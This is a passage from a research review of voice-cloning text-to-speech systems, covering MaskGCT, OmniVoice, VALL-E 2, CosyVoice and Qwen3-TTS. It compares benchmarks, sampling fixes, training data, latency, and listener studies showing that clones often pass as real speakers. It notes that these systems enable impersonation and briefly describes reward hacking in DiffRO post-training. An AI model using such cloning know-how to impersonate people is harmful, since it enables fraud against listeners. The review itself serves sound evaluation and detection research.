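MaskGCT also needs only a total length, but it generates tokens by unmasking, as NaturalSpeech 3 does. Its first stage turns text into semantic tokens, and its second turns those into 12 layers of acoustic tokens. Wang and colleagues replaced the first stage with an autoregressive model and kept the second, which allows the most direct comparison of autoregressive generation and unmasking. The Seed-TTS test set contains English and Chinese recordings, and its hard sentences include tongue twisters and long repetitions.

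| Test | Similarity, masked | Similarity, autoregressive | Word errors, masked | Word errors, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.687 | 0.672 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Seed-TTS, English | 0.717 | 0.683 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Seed-TTS, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.747 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Seed-TTS, hard sentences | 0.748 | 0.692 | 10.3% | 34.2% |

On ordinary sentences, both versions cloned voices well, and their similarity scores differed by at most 0.034. The order mattered much more for hard sentences, where the autoregressive version got a third of the words wrong. Choosing the best of five attempts halved its error rate to 17%, but the masked version had an error rate of 10% on a single attempt.

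MaskGCT shows that copying a manner of speaking doesn't require autoregression either. Listeners rated its match to the accents of non-native English speakers 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for CosyVoice and 2.77 for a reproduction of VALL-E. For matching emotion, the scores were 3.76, 3.66 and 2.63.

Its weak point is the length estimate. A separate model predicts the length by adding up phoneme durations, which the main model does not receive. When Wang and colleagues supplied the length of the real recording instead, the word error rate on LibriSpeech fell from 2.6% to 2.0%.

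### Is autoregressive speech really more varied?

Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, generated each sentence five times with seven systems and measured how much the readings differed. They converted the readings to semantic tokens and counted the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The counts agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings of how different the prosody was (a correlation of 0.77).

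On LibriSpeech, the three systems with an autoregressive stage scored between 121 and 134. Three flow-matching systems scored between 80 and 115, with F5-TTS the lowest. But MaskGCT, which uses masked generation, had the highest score at 140, and on Seed-TTS it scored within the range of the autoregressive systems. The usual claim therefore holds when autoregressive systems are compared with flow matching, but not with masked generation.

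Timing is part of the explanation. F5-TTS always produces speech of the same duration from the same text and reference. When Yang and colleagues varied the duration by up to 20% in either direction, its score rose from 80 to 101. That is still below all three autoregressive systems, so the fixed duration cannot be the only cause.

### OmniVoice and the state of the trade in 2026

*OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, simplified masked generation further by going from text to eight codebooks of acoustic tokens in one stage. It estimates the length of the speech much as F5-TTS does, but weights characters by script, because a Chinese character takes longer to say than a Latin letter.

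Two changes made this work in OmniVoice. First, it hides tokens at random across the whole grid and learns from all of them, whereas earlier systems trained on one codebook at a time. Compared with MaskGCT's way of masking, this raised similarity from 0.660 to 0.697 and cut the word error rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. Second, it starts from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, an autoregressive text model, and lets it use context in both directions. Without those weights, the word error rate was at least 2.5%, so the non-autoregressive speech model benefits from what the text model learned about language.

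Zhu and colleagues tested published versions of both families on the same LibriSpeech sentences.

| System | Generation | Hours of training speech | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | | | 0.690 | 1.87% |
| CosyVoice 3 | Autoregressive stage | 1,000,000 | 0.694 | 1.59% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Autoregressive | 5,000,000 | 0.704 | 1.60% |
| VoxCPM | Autoregressive | 1,800,000 | 0.717 | 1.74% |
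| F5-TTS | Flow matching | 100,000 | 0.655 | 1.89% |
| MaskGCT | Masked | 100,000 | 0.691 | 2.26% |
| OmniVoice, smaller dataset | Masked | 100,000 | 0.697 | 1.57% |
| OmniVoice | Masked | 581,000 | 0.729 | 1.30% |

The families overlap on both measures. The best autoregressive systems no longer make noticeably more word errors on ordinary sentences, and OmniVoice beats them on similarity with much less training speech. Listeners also rated the leading systems similarly. They preferred both OmniVoice and Qwen3-TTS to real recordings, by 0.44 and 0.40 respectively, each with a margin of error of 0.16.

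The main inconvenience of parallel generation is still having to know the length in advance. *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) describes another masked system that needs the number of frames before it starts, and its developers fine-tuned a separate language model to predict a duration for every text token. The benefit is that users can set the length themselves, which is useful for dubbing. *StellarTTS* (2026) focuses on the speed advantage of parallel generation and describes a non-autoregressive system that takes 16 steps and is meant for phones and other small devices.

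### What both designs have in common

All of these models train on at least thousands of hours of speech from many people and learn to produce speech that matches a given sample of the same voice. VALL-E continues the sample, while F5-TTS and OmniVoice fill in missing speech next to it. Training at this scale and conditioning on a reference are enough for voice cloning, whether or not the model generates speech in a fixed order. A safeguard that covered only autoregressive models would miss equally capable models that work differently.

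Ju and colleagues warn that NaturalSpeech 3 could be used to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular person. They say their experiments assumed that the target speaker agrees, and they call for a reliable detector of synthetic speech and a way to report misuse. The MaskGCT paper repeats this warning almost word for word. Chen and colleagues say that watermarks and a detection model are essential for F5-TTS.

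Anyone can download F5-TTS, MaskGCT and OmniVoice. Ju and colleagues also published FACodec, which can convert one person's recorded speech into another's voice without a text-to-speech model. OmniVoice can clone voices in more than 600 languages. For many of the languages with under ten hours of training speech, a speech recogniser got fewer than 5% of the characters wrong when transcribing OmniVoice's output.

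## How reliability, data and speed improved

The first version of VALL-E got about 6% of words wrong and was slow. By 2026, the best autoregressive systems had word error rates no higher than those of real recordings on ordinary sentences, and some began to speak within about a tenth of a second.

### Why sampled speech goes wrong

Ten words of speech can take several hundred tokens, as Tu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Enabling Beam Search for Language Model-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024). The model draws each token at random, so it has hundreds of chances to pick a bad one. If one draw in a thousand is bad enough to garble a sound, the chance of at least one such draw over 500 tokens is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. The bad token stays in the sequence, and the model conditions every later token on it.

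VALL-E also doesn't explicitly track its position in the text, so it can skip or repeat words when it attends to the wrong phoneme. This is more likely when the text contains repeated phrases.

Removing the randomness, as beam search does, makes matters worse because the model gets stuck in loops or silence. After a run of silent tokens, the most probable next token is usually another silent one. Tu and colleagues note that reducing the randomness too far can have the same effect.

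### Repetition-aware sampling

Nucleus sampling is a compromise between these extremes. It ranks the possible tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, and draws only from that group. A small share prevents most bad draws but can still cause loops. Chen and colleagues therefore gave VALL-E 2 a rule for leaving them:

1. Compute the probability of every possible next token.
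2. Draw one by nucleus sampling.
3. Count how often that token occurs in the last 10 tokens, and divide by 10.
4. If the result is above 0.1, discard the token and draw again from all possible tokens.
5. Add the token to the sequence and repeat.

Suppose a silent token has probability 0.6, two other sounds have 0.25 and 0.1, and the remaining tokens share 0.05. If the nucleus must cover a probability of 0.5, the silent token fills it alone, so step 2 always picks silence. But if eight of the last ten tokens were that silent token, the ratio is 0.8, and step 4 draws again with a 40% chance of a different token. If the probabilities stayed the same, the chance of ten more silent tokens in a row would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

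With one sample per sentence, the rule cut the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 3.1% to 1.5%. The rate for real recordings was 1.6%, and this comparison is one of the results behind the paper's claim of human parity. On VCTK, with three seconds of reference speech, the rate fell from 2.4% to 0.9%. Chen and colleagues used the same trained networks with both sampling methods, so the improvement came entirely from how tokens were chosen, and the extra draw takes almost no time.

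Generating five versions and keeping the best worked about as well, with an error rate of 0.8% for VALL-E and 0.7% for VALL-E 2. But it takes five times the computing, and the test overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose the best version with the same speech recogniser that produced the final scores.

Alibaba added repetition-aware sampling to CosyVoice's public code in August 2024, according to the model page *Fun CosyVoice3 0.5B 2512*. Tu and colleagues modified beam search instead. Their version follows five candidate sequences and penalises any token that occurred in the last 50 steps or that another candidate has just used. In VoiceCraft, an English system, they multiply a repeated token's log probability by 10, which turns a probability of 0.6 into about 0.006.

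This cut VoiceCraft's word error rate on podcast and YouTube speech from 5.7% to 3.7%, and CosyVoice's Chinese character error rate from 3.8% to 2.1%. Listeners preferred the new version in 72% of comparisons for VoiceCraft and 62% for CosyVoice. But Tu and colleagues note that many of the randomly sampled readings were more expressive, so some of the variety that causes errors is also desirable.

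### Fewer, larger steps

VALL-E takes 75 autoregressive steps per second of speech. VALL-E 2 can take fewer by predicting several neighbouring first-codebook tokens in one step. The last column of the table shows results with ten seconds of reference speech, which makes the sequence much longer.

| Tokens per step | Steps for 10 seconds | Word errors, LibriSpeech | Similarity, LibriSpeech | Word errors, VCTK |
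|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 1.5% | 0.643 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 375 | 1.5% | 0.635 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 188 | 2.2% | 0.615 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 94 | 4.2% | 0.566 | 8.0% |

Predicting tokens in pairs halves the number of steps with almost no increase in errors, and with a long reference it reduces them. Groups of four make fewer errors than the original VALL-E, which scored 3.1% and 5.8% in these tests, but groups of eight make more in both. The model computes the probabilities for a whole group at once, so it cannot use the first seven tokens to choose the eighth. Eight tokens last 107 milliseconds, about as long as a whole phoneme, which is probably too much speech to predict without that information.

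Later developers shortened the sequence in the tokeniser instead. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* compares versions with 25 and 12.5 steps per second. The 12.5-step version made fewer word errors on short English sentences (1.2% against 1.5%) but more on Chinese texts of up to 2,000 words (2.4% against 1.5%).

### Holding the model to the text

*VALL-E R* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dealt with skipping and repetition more directly. The model predicts a phoneme along with each speech token, and at every step it can only stay on the current phoneme or move to the next, so it cannot skip a phoneme or go back. It stops when it has covered them all. The model still samples the speech tokens, so the delivery can vary. It also merges neighbouring tokens in the first codebook, and generation takes over 60% less time.

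Like NaturalSpeech 3, VALL-E R needs the timing of every phoneme in its training speech. Chen and colleagues object that the programs that supply these timings make mistakes, and that this extra step makes it harder to train on more data. The large systems that followed, CosyVoice 3 and Qwen3-TTS, relied instead on more speech and further training.

### From 60,000 hours to five million

VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of speech, an exceptional amount in 2023. CosyVoice 2 used about 167,000 hours in 2024, CosyVoice 3 about a million in 2025, and Qwen3-TTS more than five million by January 2026.

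Speech recognisers made this growth possible, because there was too much audio for people to transcribe. In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned audiobooks, videos and podcasts into training data for languages other than Chinese and English. They split each recording by speaker into pieces shorter than 30 seconds, removed noise, and ran three different recognisers. They kept a transcript only if the recognisers disagreed on fewer than 15% of the words on average.

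They then corrected the punctuation to match the speech, adding a comma at pauses of at least 300 milliseconds and removing punctuation where the pause was 50 milliseconds or less. Finally, they discarded clips that were unusually short or long for their text. Some of the training speech was synthetic. For example, CosyVoice 2 generated speech from texts full of numbers and symbols to train its successor to pronounce them.

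More training data greatly reduced CosyVoice 3's errors at first. On the English Seed-TTS test, the model got 6.6% of words wrong when trained on 3,000 hours of speech, 2.5% with 170,000 hours, and 2.0% with a million. On the hard Chinese sentences, its character error rate fell from 27.6% to 7.0% and then to 6.1%. Part of the last increase in data went to new languages and dialects, which may explain why it improved these two results so little.

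Hours of training data are also a poor guide to how different systems compare. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists a word error rate of 2.2% and a speaker similarity of 0.709 for IndexTTS2, which was trained on 55,000 hours. The larger CosyVoice 3 model was trained on about a million hours and has nearly the same scores, 2.2% and 0.720. Llasa, trained on 250,000 hours, does worse than both.

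The collections of a million hours or more are private, but public ones have grown too. F5-TTS and MaskGCT were trained on Emilia, which has about 100,000 hours of speech. The Spark-TTS team assembled VoxBox, also about 100,000 hours, from open datasets and labelled it by gender, pitch and speed. The largest public one is the 615,000-hour English pool that Kim and colleagues built from ten existing datasets and 335,000 hours of YouTube audio, which they transcribed with OpenAI's Whisper.

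The transcripts in this pool contain many errors. When Kim and colleagues checked them with a smaller recogniser, its output differed on 24% of the words on average, although some of those mistakes were the recogniser's own. They filtered out clips with poor sound, little speech or doubtful transcripts, which left 510,000 hours. The licences also vary, and Kim and colleagues list one of Emilia's two parts as closed to commercial use.

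Their model, which is non-autoregressive like F5-TTS, reached a word error rate of 1.8% and a similarity of 0.749 on the English Seed-TTS test. Qwen3-TTS made fewer errors (1.5%) but scored lower for similarity (0.715). Private data is therefore no longer necessary to build a leading English voice cloner. A smaller version of their model, about the size of F5-TTS, was only slightly better than F5-TTS despite being trained on five times as much data, so the larger network accounted for much of the gain in similarity.

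### Preferences and rewards

Predicting the next token teaches a model to imitate its training speech, including the mistakes. Developers now add a second stage, post-training, which trains the model to produce output that scores well on a chosen measure.

One method is direct preference optimisation. For CosyVoice 2, Du and colleagues generated several versions of a sentence and used word errors and speaker similarity to pick a better one, $\mu^w$, and a worse one, $\mu^l$. Write $\pi$ for the probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the probability under the original. Training minimises

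$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\mu^w)}{\pi_0(\mu^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\mu^l)}{\pi_0(\mu^l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the better version gains probability relative to the worse one. The method is expensive because the system has to generate complete audio for every candidate.

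CosyVoice 3 avoids that problem with differentiable reward optimisation, or DiffRO, which scores the speech tokens directly. A separate recogniser takes the tokens as input, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct text. Drawing tokens at random would normally block the training signal from passing back from the recogniser to the language model, so DiffRO replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. A penalty keeps the new token probabilities close to the original ones.

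The table shows error rates for the smaller CosyVoice 3 model, counted in words for English and in characters for the other languages.

| Test | Before DiffRO | After DiffRO |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS, Chinese | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Seed-TTS, English | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Seed-TTS, hard sentences | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CV3-Eval, English | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| CV3-Eval, Japanese | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| CV3-Eval, Korean | 12.8% | 4.0% |

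The gains were largest in languages with little training speech. Du and colleagues measured errors with different recognisers from the one that gave the reward, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from adapting to that recogniser. DiffRO probably also explains why this report gave two error rates earlier for CosyVoice 3 on Chinese speech from a Japanese reference, 6.9% for the smaller model without DiffRO and 3.1% for the larger model with it.

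DiffRO can also raise the rewarded score while making other qualities worse. On the English Seed-TTS test, similarity fell from 0.718 to 0.695. Du and colleagues also tried rewarding emotion. For texts with no happy content, the share of clips that a classifier recognised as happy rose from 64% to 98%, but pronunciation got worse. *RRPO* (2025) treats this "reward hacking" as DiffRO's main weakness and tries to make the scoring model harder to exploit. DiffRO also leaves the flow-matching stage unchanged, although that stage has the most influence on the voice. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) names it as the next part to train this way.

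Qwen3-TTS went through two stages of post-training, first preference optimisation on pairs based on human feedback, then training with rewards set by fixed rules. The finished system had a word error rate of 1.2% on the English Seed-TTS test, lower than CosyVoice 3's best of 1.5%. Its developers published scores only for the finished system, so it is impossible to tell how much of that lead came from post-training.

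### Speaking before the sentence is finished

Speed matters more in a live conversation than in a recorded message because the other person has to wait for each reply. That wait includes the time to recognise what they said, compose an answer and produce the first sound. People usually leave only a fraction of a second between turns, so a clone that starts seconds late will seem wrong however good the voice is. *TigerTTS* (2026) notes that interactive systems tend to be judged on first-packet latency, the time from receiving the text to producing the first playable audio.

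VALL-E cannot play any sound until it has generated the whole sentence, because its second model needs the first codebook for the entire sentence. The reproduction that Ju and colleagues tested took 4.5 seconds to generate each second of speech, so a five-second reply would begin after more than 20 seconds.

Streaming systems play the beginning of a sentence while they generate the rest. In CosyVoice 2, the language model can alternate five text tokens with 15 speech tokens (0.6 seconds of speech), so it can start before a chatbot has finished writing its answer. The flow-matching stage normally uses the whole sentence, so Du and colleagues trained it with varying amounts of future speech, from none to all. It can then produce the first chunk with little future speech and use more for later chunks.

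They give the delay before the first sound as

$$L = M\,(d_{lm} + d_{fm} + d_{voc})$$

where $M$ is 15 and the three terms are the times that the language model, flow matching and vocoder take per speech token. If these were 10, 4 and 1 milliseconds, the delay would be 225 milliseconds. In a voice chat, the time the chatbot needs to write five text tokens comes on top. *TigerTTS* puts CosyVoice 2's streaming mode at 0.8 seconds of computing per second of speech, which suggests a delay of about half a second for the first chunk.

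Streaming hardly affected accuracy on ordinary English and Chinese sentences. On hard sentences, the error rate rose from 6.8% to 8.1%, mostly because the language model had less of the text to work from.

Newer systems start speaking sooner because they need fewer tokens to produce the first sound. The version of Qwen3-TTS that uses 25 tokens per second must generate 16 tokens first because its flow-matching stage looks ahead, and this takes 150 milliseconds. The version that uses 12.5 frames per second needs four frames and no look-ahead, and a model of the same size takes 101 milliseconds. *Faster IndexTTS-2* (2026) describes how to hide the joins between chunks of audio by overlapping the chunks slightly and fading each into the next.

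Better software also cut the delay of *Alania-2* from 74 to 32 milliseconds without changing the audio. When *Alania-2* is used through its programming interface, a cloned voice starts after 109 milliseconds and a built-in voice after 97, so cloning adds only 12 milliseconds. *TontaubeV1* (2026) reports a delay of about 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

| System (2026) | Delay before first sound | Conditions |
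|---|---|---|
| Alania-2 | 32 ms | Model alone, one stream |
| Alania-2 | 109 ms | Cloned voice through the interface |
| Qwen3-TTS, smaller model | 97 ms | One stream |
| Qwen3-TTS, smaller model | 299 ms | Six streams at once |
| TontaubeV1 | About 200 ms | One text, model already loaded |

The developers used different hardware, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable, and a phone or internet connection would add to each delay. But a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds is short enough for conversation if the speech recogniser and the chatbot are also fast.

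Once playback starts, the system must also generate speech at least as fast as it plays. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) takes 9.6 milliseconds to produce each 80 milliseconds of sound, and Qwen3-TTS takes 20.3 on the same graphics card, so both are much faster than playback.

*X2Streaming-TTS* (2026) explains that many streaming systems still wait for a complete sentence of text. Du, Roche and Lai built a system at NVIDIA that starts after the first few words (*Streaming T5-based Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Limited Lookahead*, 2026). Later words may change how the earlier ones should sound, but a system cannot change speech it has already played. X2Streaming-TTS therefore holds back speech when it is uncertain.

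### Adjusting a model to one speaker

Zero-shot cloning removed the need to retrain a model for each voice, but further training can still bring the copy closer to the original voice. In October 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Fixed Targets*, training the one-billion-parameter version of Llasa on a single recording per person.

Ordinary training on that recording often produced blank speech, because the model learned to output the end marker straight after the reference tokens. In cloning, the same tokens come just before the new sentence, so the model stopped at once. Training on varied sentences that the model had already generated in the cloned voice solved this but caused more word errors.

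Two other methods worked better because the model learned from speech it generated during training. In the first, the model generates eight versions of each new sentence, and a verification model scores their similarity to the recording. Training then makes versions with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. In the second method, self-distillation, a copy of the original model receives the reference speech, and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities without the reference.

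| Method | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.7% | 0.574 | |
| Ordinary training on the recording | 18.2% | 0.536 | 5.8 |
| Training on generated speech | 8.3% | 0.586 | 14.8 |
| Self-distillation with new sentences | 3.7% | 0.609 | 33.8 |
| Similarity reward | 3.0% | 0.647 | 262.2 |

The similarity reward gave the best scores, but it trained the model on the same kind of measure that the test used. Listeners rated only naturalness, which barely changed (3.87 out of 5, against 3.83 without further training), so it is unclear whether they would notice the closer match. The adapted Llasa also scored below CosyVoice 3, which reached about 0.7 on the same test without training on the speaker.

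## How close the clones come to human speech

In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft announced that VALL-E 2 was the first system to clone unfamiliar voices with "human parity". They defined parity as scoring better than real recordings on word error rate, naturalness (CMOS) and similarity to the speaker (SMOS).

The main listening test used one sentence from each of 40 LibriSpeech readers. VALL-E 2 generated each sentence using another recording of the same reader as reference speech, and 20 native speakers of American English rated the clips. The scores in the last column come from a larger set of LibriSpeech sentences.

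| Speech | CMOS | SMOS | Speaker similarity (SIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.000 | 4.13 ± 0.32 | 0.779 |
| VALL-E, retrained | -0.268 | 4.45 ± 0.28 | 0.633 |
| VALL-E 2 | +0.033 | 4.61 ± 0.19 | 0.643 |
| VALL-E 2, two tokens per step | -0.167 | 4.51 ± 0.26 | 0.635 |

The clones and the human recordings are tied on naturalness. The clones' lead of 0.033 is about a thirtieth of one step on the CMOS scale, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The version that generates two tokens per step scored slightly below the recordings.

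### How a clone can outscore the speaker

Listeners rated VALL-E 2's clones as more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings. This is possible because they compared each clip with the reference recording, and the same person can sound different from one recording to the next. A reader may be more tired, read faster or sit further from the microphone. VALL-E 2 tends to copy these qualities along with the voice. The retrained VALL-E also scored higher than the recordings on similarity, although listeners found it less natural.

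Real speech still scored higher on the verification model, at 0.779 to the clones' 0.643. Such a model is trained to recognise a person across different recordings, so a matching mood or pace should raise the score less. The codec accounts for almost half of the gap. When Chen and colleagues used it to compress and rebuild the real recordings, the score fell to 0.715.

The claim is weaker on VCTK, where the listeners rated clones of 60 people. They slightly preferred the clones for naturalness at every length of reference speech, by 0.08 to 0.22, but the clones did less well on similarity.

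| Reference speech | SMOS, real recordings | SMOS, VALL-E 2 | SMOS, VALL-E 2 with two tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| 5 seconds | 4.53 | 4.28 | 4.14 |
| 10 seconds | 4.74 | 3.95 | 4.26 |

At best, VALL-E 2 tied with real speech when given three seconds of reference speech, and real speech was ahead at five and ten seconds. With three seconds, VALL-E 2 also got 0.9% of words wrong, against 0.3% for the recordings, unless Chen and colleagues chose the best of five attempts. By their own definition, a single attempt did not reach parity on VCTK. They limit their conclusion to these two datasets, both of people reading English aloud.

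### Seed-TTS-eval

Developers now mostly compare their systems on Seed-TTS-eval, a benchmark that the Chinese company ByteDance published in 2024 with its Seed-TTS system. According to *WavTTS* (2026), the English part has 1,088 samples from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, and the Chinese part has 2,020 from DiDiSpeech, a Mandarin collection. A second Chinese set contains the hard sentences.

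For each sample, the system speaks a given sentence in the voice of a short reference recording, and other models evaluate the result without human listeners. Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the English output, and Paraformer, a Chinese recogniser, transcribes the Chinese. A verification model based on WavLM compares the clone with the original reference.

The table shows how scores on the English part have changed. CosyVoice 2 and Spark-TTS represent the state of the field in early 2025.

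| System | Date | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS | 2024 | 2.3% | 0.76 |
| CosyVoice 2 | December 2024 | 2.6% | 0.65 |
| Spark-TTS | March 2025 | 2.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 1.2% | 0.72 |
| dots.tts | June 2026 | 1.3% | 0.77 |

The Seed-TTS scores are those listed in *FireRedAudio* (2026). The similarity score for Qwen3-TTS comes from the later test by Kim and colleagues, in which the model had a slightly higher word error rate.

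The newest system in the table, dots.tts, is an autoregressive model that generates continuous vectors, as VoxCPM2 does. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million hours of speech and published the weights. In Chinese it got 0.94% of characters wrong and scored 0.81 for similarity, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026).

Word errors have fallen by almost half since 2024, but the best similarity score has barely moved. Seed-TTS already scored 0.76 in 2024, and the main change since then is that people can download a system that does as well. On hard sentences, dots.tts still got 6.6% of characters wrong, while the smaller CosyVoice 3 model had reached 5.1% a year earlier.

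Small differences in error rate between the top systems mean little. If the English test sentences average ten words, they total about 11,000 words, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points is about 11 words. Developers also choose which systems to compare theirs with. *FireRedAudio* reports the lowest average error among the systems it compares, 1.20%, but the two figures for dots.tts average 1.12%.

The papers also don't all use the same verification model. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured similarity with ERes2Net in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, so their scores don't belong in the table above. *ImageTTS* (2026) avoids some of these problems by rerunning every system under the same conditions. Qwen3-TTS led on most measures in that test, and VoxCPM2 did particularly well on Chinese accuracy.

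### When the benchmark is too easy

The dots.tts team write that speech synthesis has "largely solved intelligibility" on standard tests of read speech. Zhu and colleagues' LibriSpeech comparison supports this: several cloning systems had fewer word errors and higher similarity scores than real recordings.

Once a clone's word error rate is below that of real speech, lowering it further doesn't make the clone more human. Recognisers make mistakes on real recordings partly because people mumble, hesitate and have accents. A system can therefore improve its score by speaking more clearly and evenly than people do. Xiang and colleagues guard against this by rewarding their language model in training for varied delivery and plausible pauses as well as correct words, in part to discourage what they call "mechanical collapse".

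Speaker similarity scores have a similar limit. If a clone scores higher than a second real recording of the same person, this means only that the clone is closer to the reference clip, not that it sounds more like the person.

The tests are also narrow. Xiang and colleagues point out that tests on short, clean sentences can miss failures in other languages and dialects, in long texts and with poor recordings. In the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), OmniVoice's error rate on a multilingual test was 3.4% in one language and 33.4% in another, and the error rate of Higgs Audio v3, another recent system, ranged from 5.6% to 28.6%. Some of this difference comes from the speech recognisers used to measure errors, which are less accurate in some languages. Even so, an error rate of 1.3% in English is a poor guide to how a system will do in other languages.

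The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a public leaderboard for which people hear two clips without knowing which system made each and choose the better one. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS ranked first on 16 July 2026, in a statistical tie with Simba 3.2. However, the leaderboard compares each company's built-in voices, so it doesn't measure cloning.

### Preferred, but still recognised as a machine

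A listener may prefer a synthetic clip and still know that it is synthetic. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) played listeners one clip at a time and asked whether a human or a machine had produced it. They recruited 135 native speakers of American English online and collected more than 30,000 ratings. The "human fooling rate" is the share of clips that listeners call human.

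Listeners called real recordings human only 74% of the time on average across three standard collections of read speech, so a perfect clone should match that figure. StyleTTS 2, the best open system, reached 51%, and F5-TTS reached 47%.

StyleTTS 2 and F5-TTS had both scored better than real speech in their developers' own tests. StyleTTS 2 had a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) of +0.28 on LJSpeech, a set of recordings by one reader, and F5-TTS scored +0.31 on the English part of Seed-TTS-eval. But listeners judged StyleTTS 2's LJSpeech clips to be human 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real recordings. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that people who compare a clip with a reference favor clips that resemble it and overlook signs that they are synthetic. They add that monotonous reference recordings are easy to imitate.

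Commercial systems did much better. The researchers also cloned two professional actors from Expresso, a collection of expressive conversational speech. Quality ratings in the table are out of 100.

| Speech | Called human | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71% | 85 |
| Real recordings | 71% | 75 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 70% | 80 |
| F5-TTS | 50% | 71 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 45% | 68 |
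| XTTS | 42% | 77 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 39% | 71 |
| VoiceCraft | 31% | 49 |

XTTS shows most clearly that how good speech sounds is a separate question from whether it sounds human. Listeners rated the quality of its speech slightly above that of the real actors, but judged it to be human much less often.

In a follow-up with 15 listeners, the most common complaint about open systems was a "digital" voice quality, which listeners reported for 36% of clips, compared with 9% for commercial systems and 7% for real speech. Unnatural pauses and flat delivery came next. Training F5-TTS further on 40 hours of expressive speech raised its fooling rate only from 50% to 52%.

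All five open systems are older than CosyVoice 3, Qwen3-TTS and dots.tts, so the gap between open and commercial systems may well have shrunk since. The commercial result is also based on only two voices, although a larger study found a similar result.

### Forty voices and their clones

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether clones sound more real than people, as other researchers have found for AI-generated faces. In October 2024 they used ElevenLabs to clone 40 VCTK speakers from about four minutes of speech each. They had 50 British listeners judge one sentence from each clone and a different one from the real speaker.

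The listeners called 58% of the clones human and 62% of the real voices, a difference small enough to be chance. To separate real discrimination from a habit of answering "human", the researchers calculated a measure called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, and $F$ is the share of clones that the listener calls human. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from 50%, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A listener who cannot tell the two apart has a $d'$ of zero, however often they answer "human". With $H$ at 62% and $F$ at 58%, $d'$ is about $0.31 - 0.20 \approx 0.1$. The average $d'$ over the 50 listeners was also 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero.

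A second experiment mixed the clones with voices that ElevenLabs had invented from a description of gender, age and accent. Listeners called 72% of the real voices human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices. Copying a particular person's voice gave much more convincing speech than inventing a voice, at least with 2024 software. A few individual clones sounded more human than real people, but clones on average did not.

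The clones were tested under favourable conditions. The researchers replaced any clip with audible flaws and removed noise and breaths from all the recordings, real and cloned. They reason that a fraudster would also pick the best clips. But breaths and hesitations may help people recognise a real voice, and removing them from the real recordings may have made the task harder.

### Recognising the speaker

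Impersonation also depends on whether listeners take the clone for a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested this with 220 Americans who had recorded themselves at home. They cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, using only the speaker's first two recordings.

In the main experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial.

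| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and that person's clone | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Listeners accepted a clone as the original speaker about four times out of five. They usually told two similar speakers apart, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes.

Another 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.7, so these listeners did clearly better than those in the study by Lavan and colleagues. The clones were made from less reference speech, the clips still contained breaths and background noise, and some of the speech was spontaneous.

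Longer clips and unscripted speech made the fakes easier to detect. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who doubts a caller should keep them talking and ask open-ended questions.

They also looked at the cues listeners relied on. Many listeners mentioned background noise, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. Every listener correctly judged the same six clips, all of them real, which contained mouth clicks, noise and plenty of "um" and "ah". Farid is a co-founder of GetReal Labs, which develops tools to detect AI-generated content.

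### Doubting real recordings

The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game in which players hear a clip in English, decide whether it is real or fake, and then see the right answer. Müller and Choong analysed 35,532 judgments by 1,768 players and compared them with those from a similar game from 2021. The fakes came from 138 systems.

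| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
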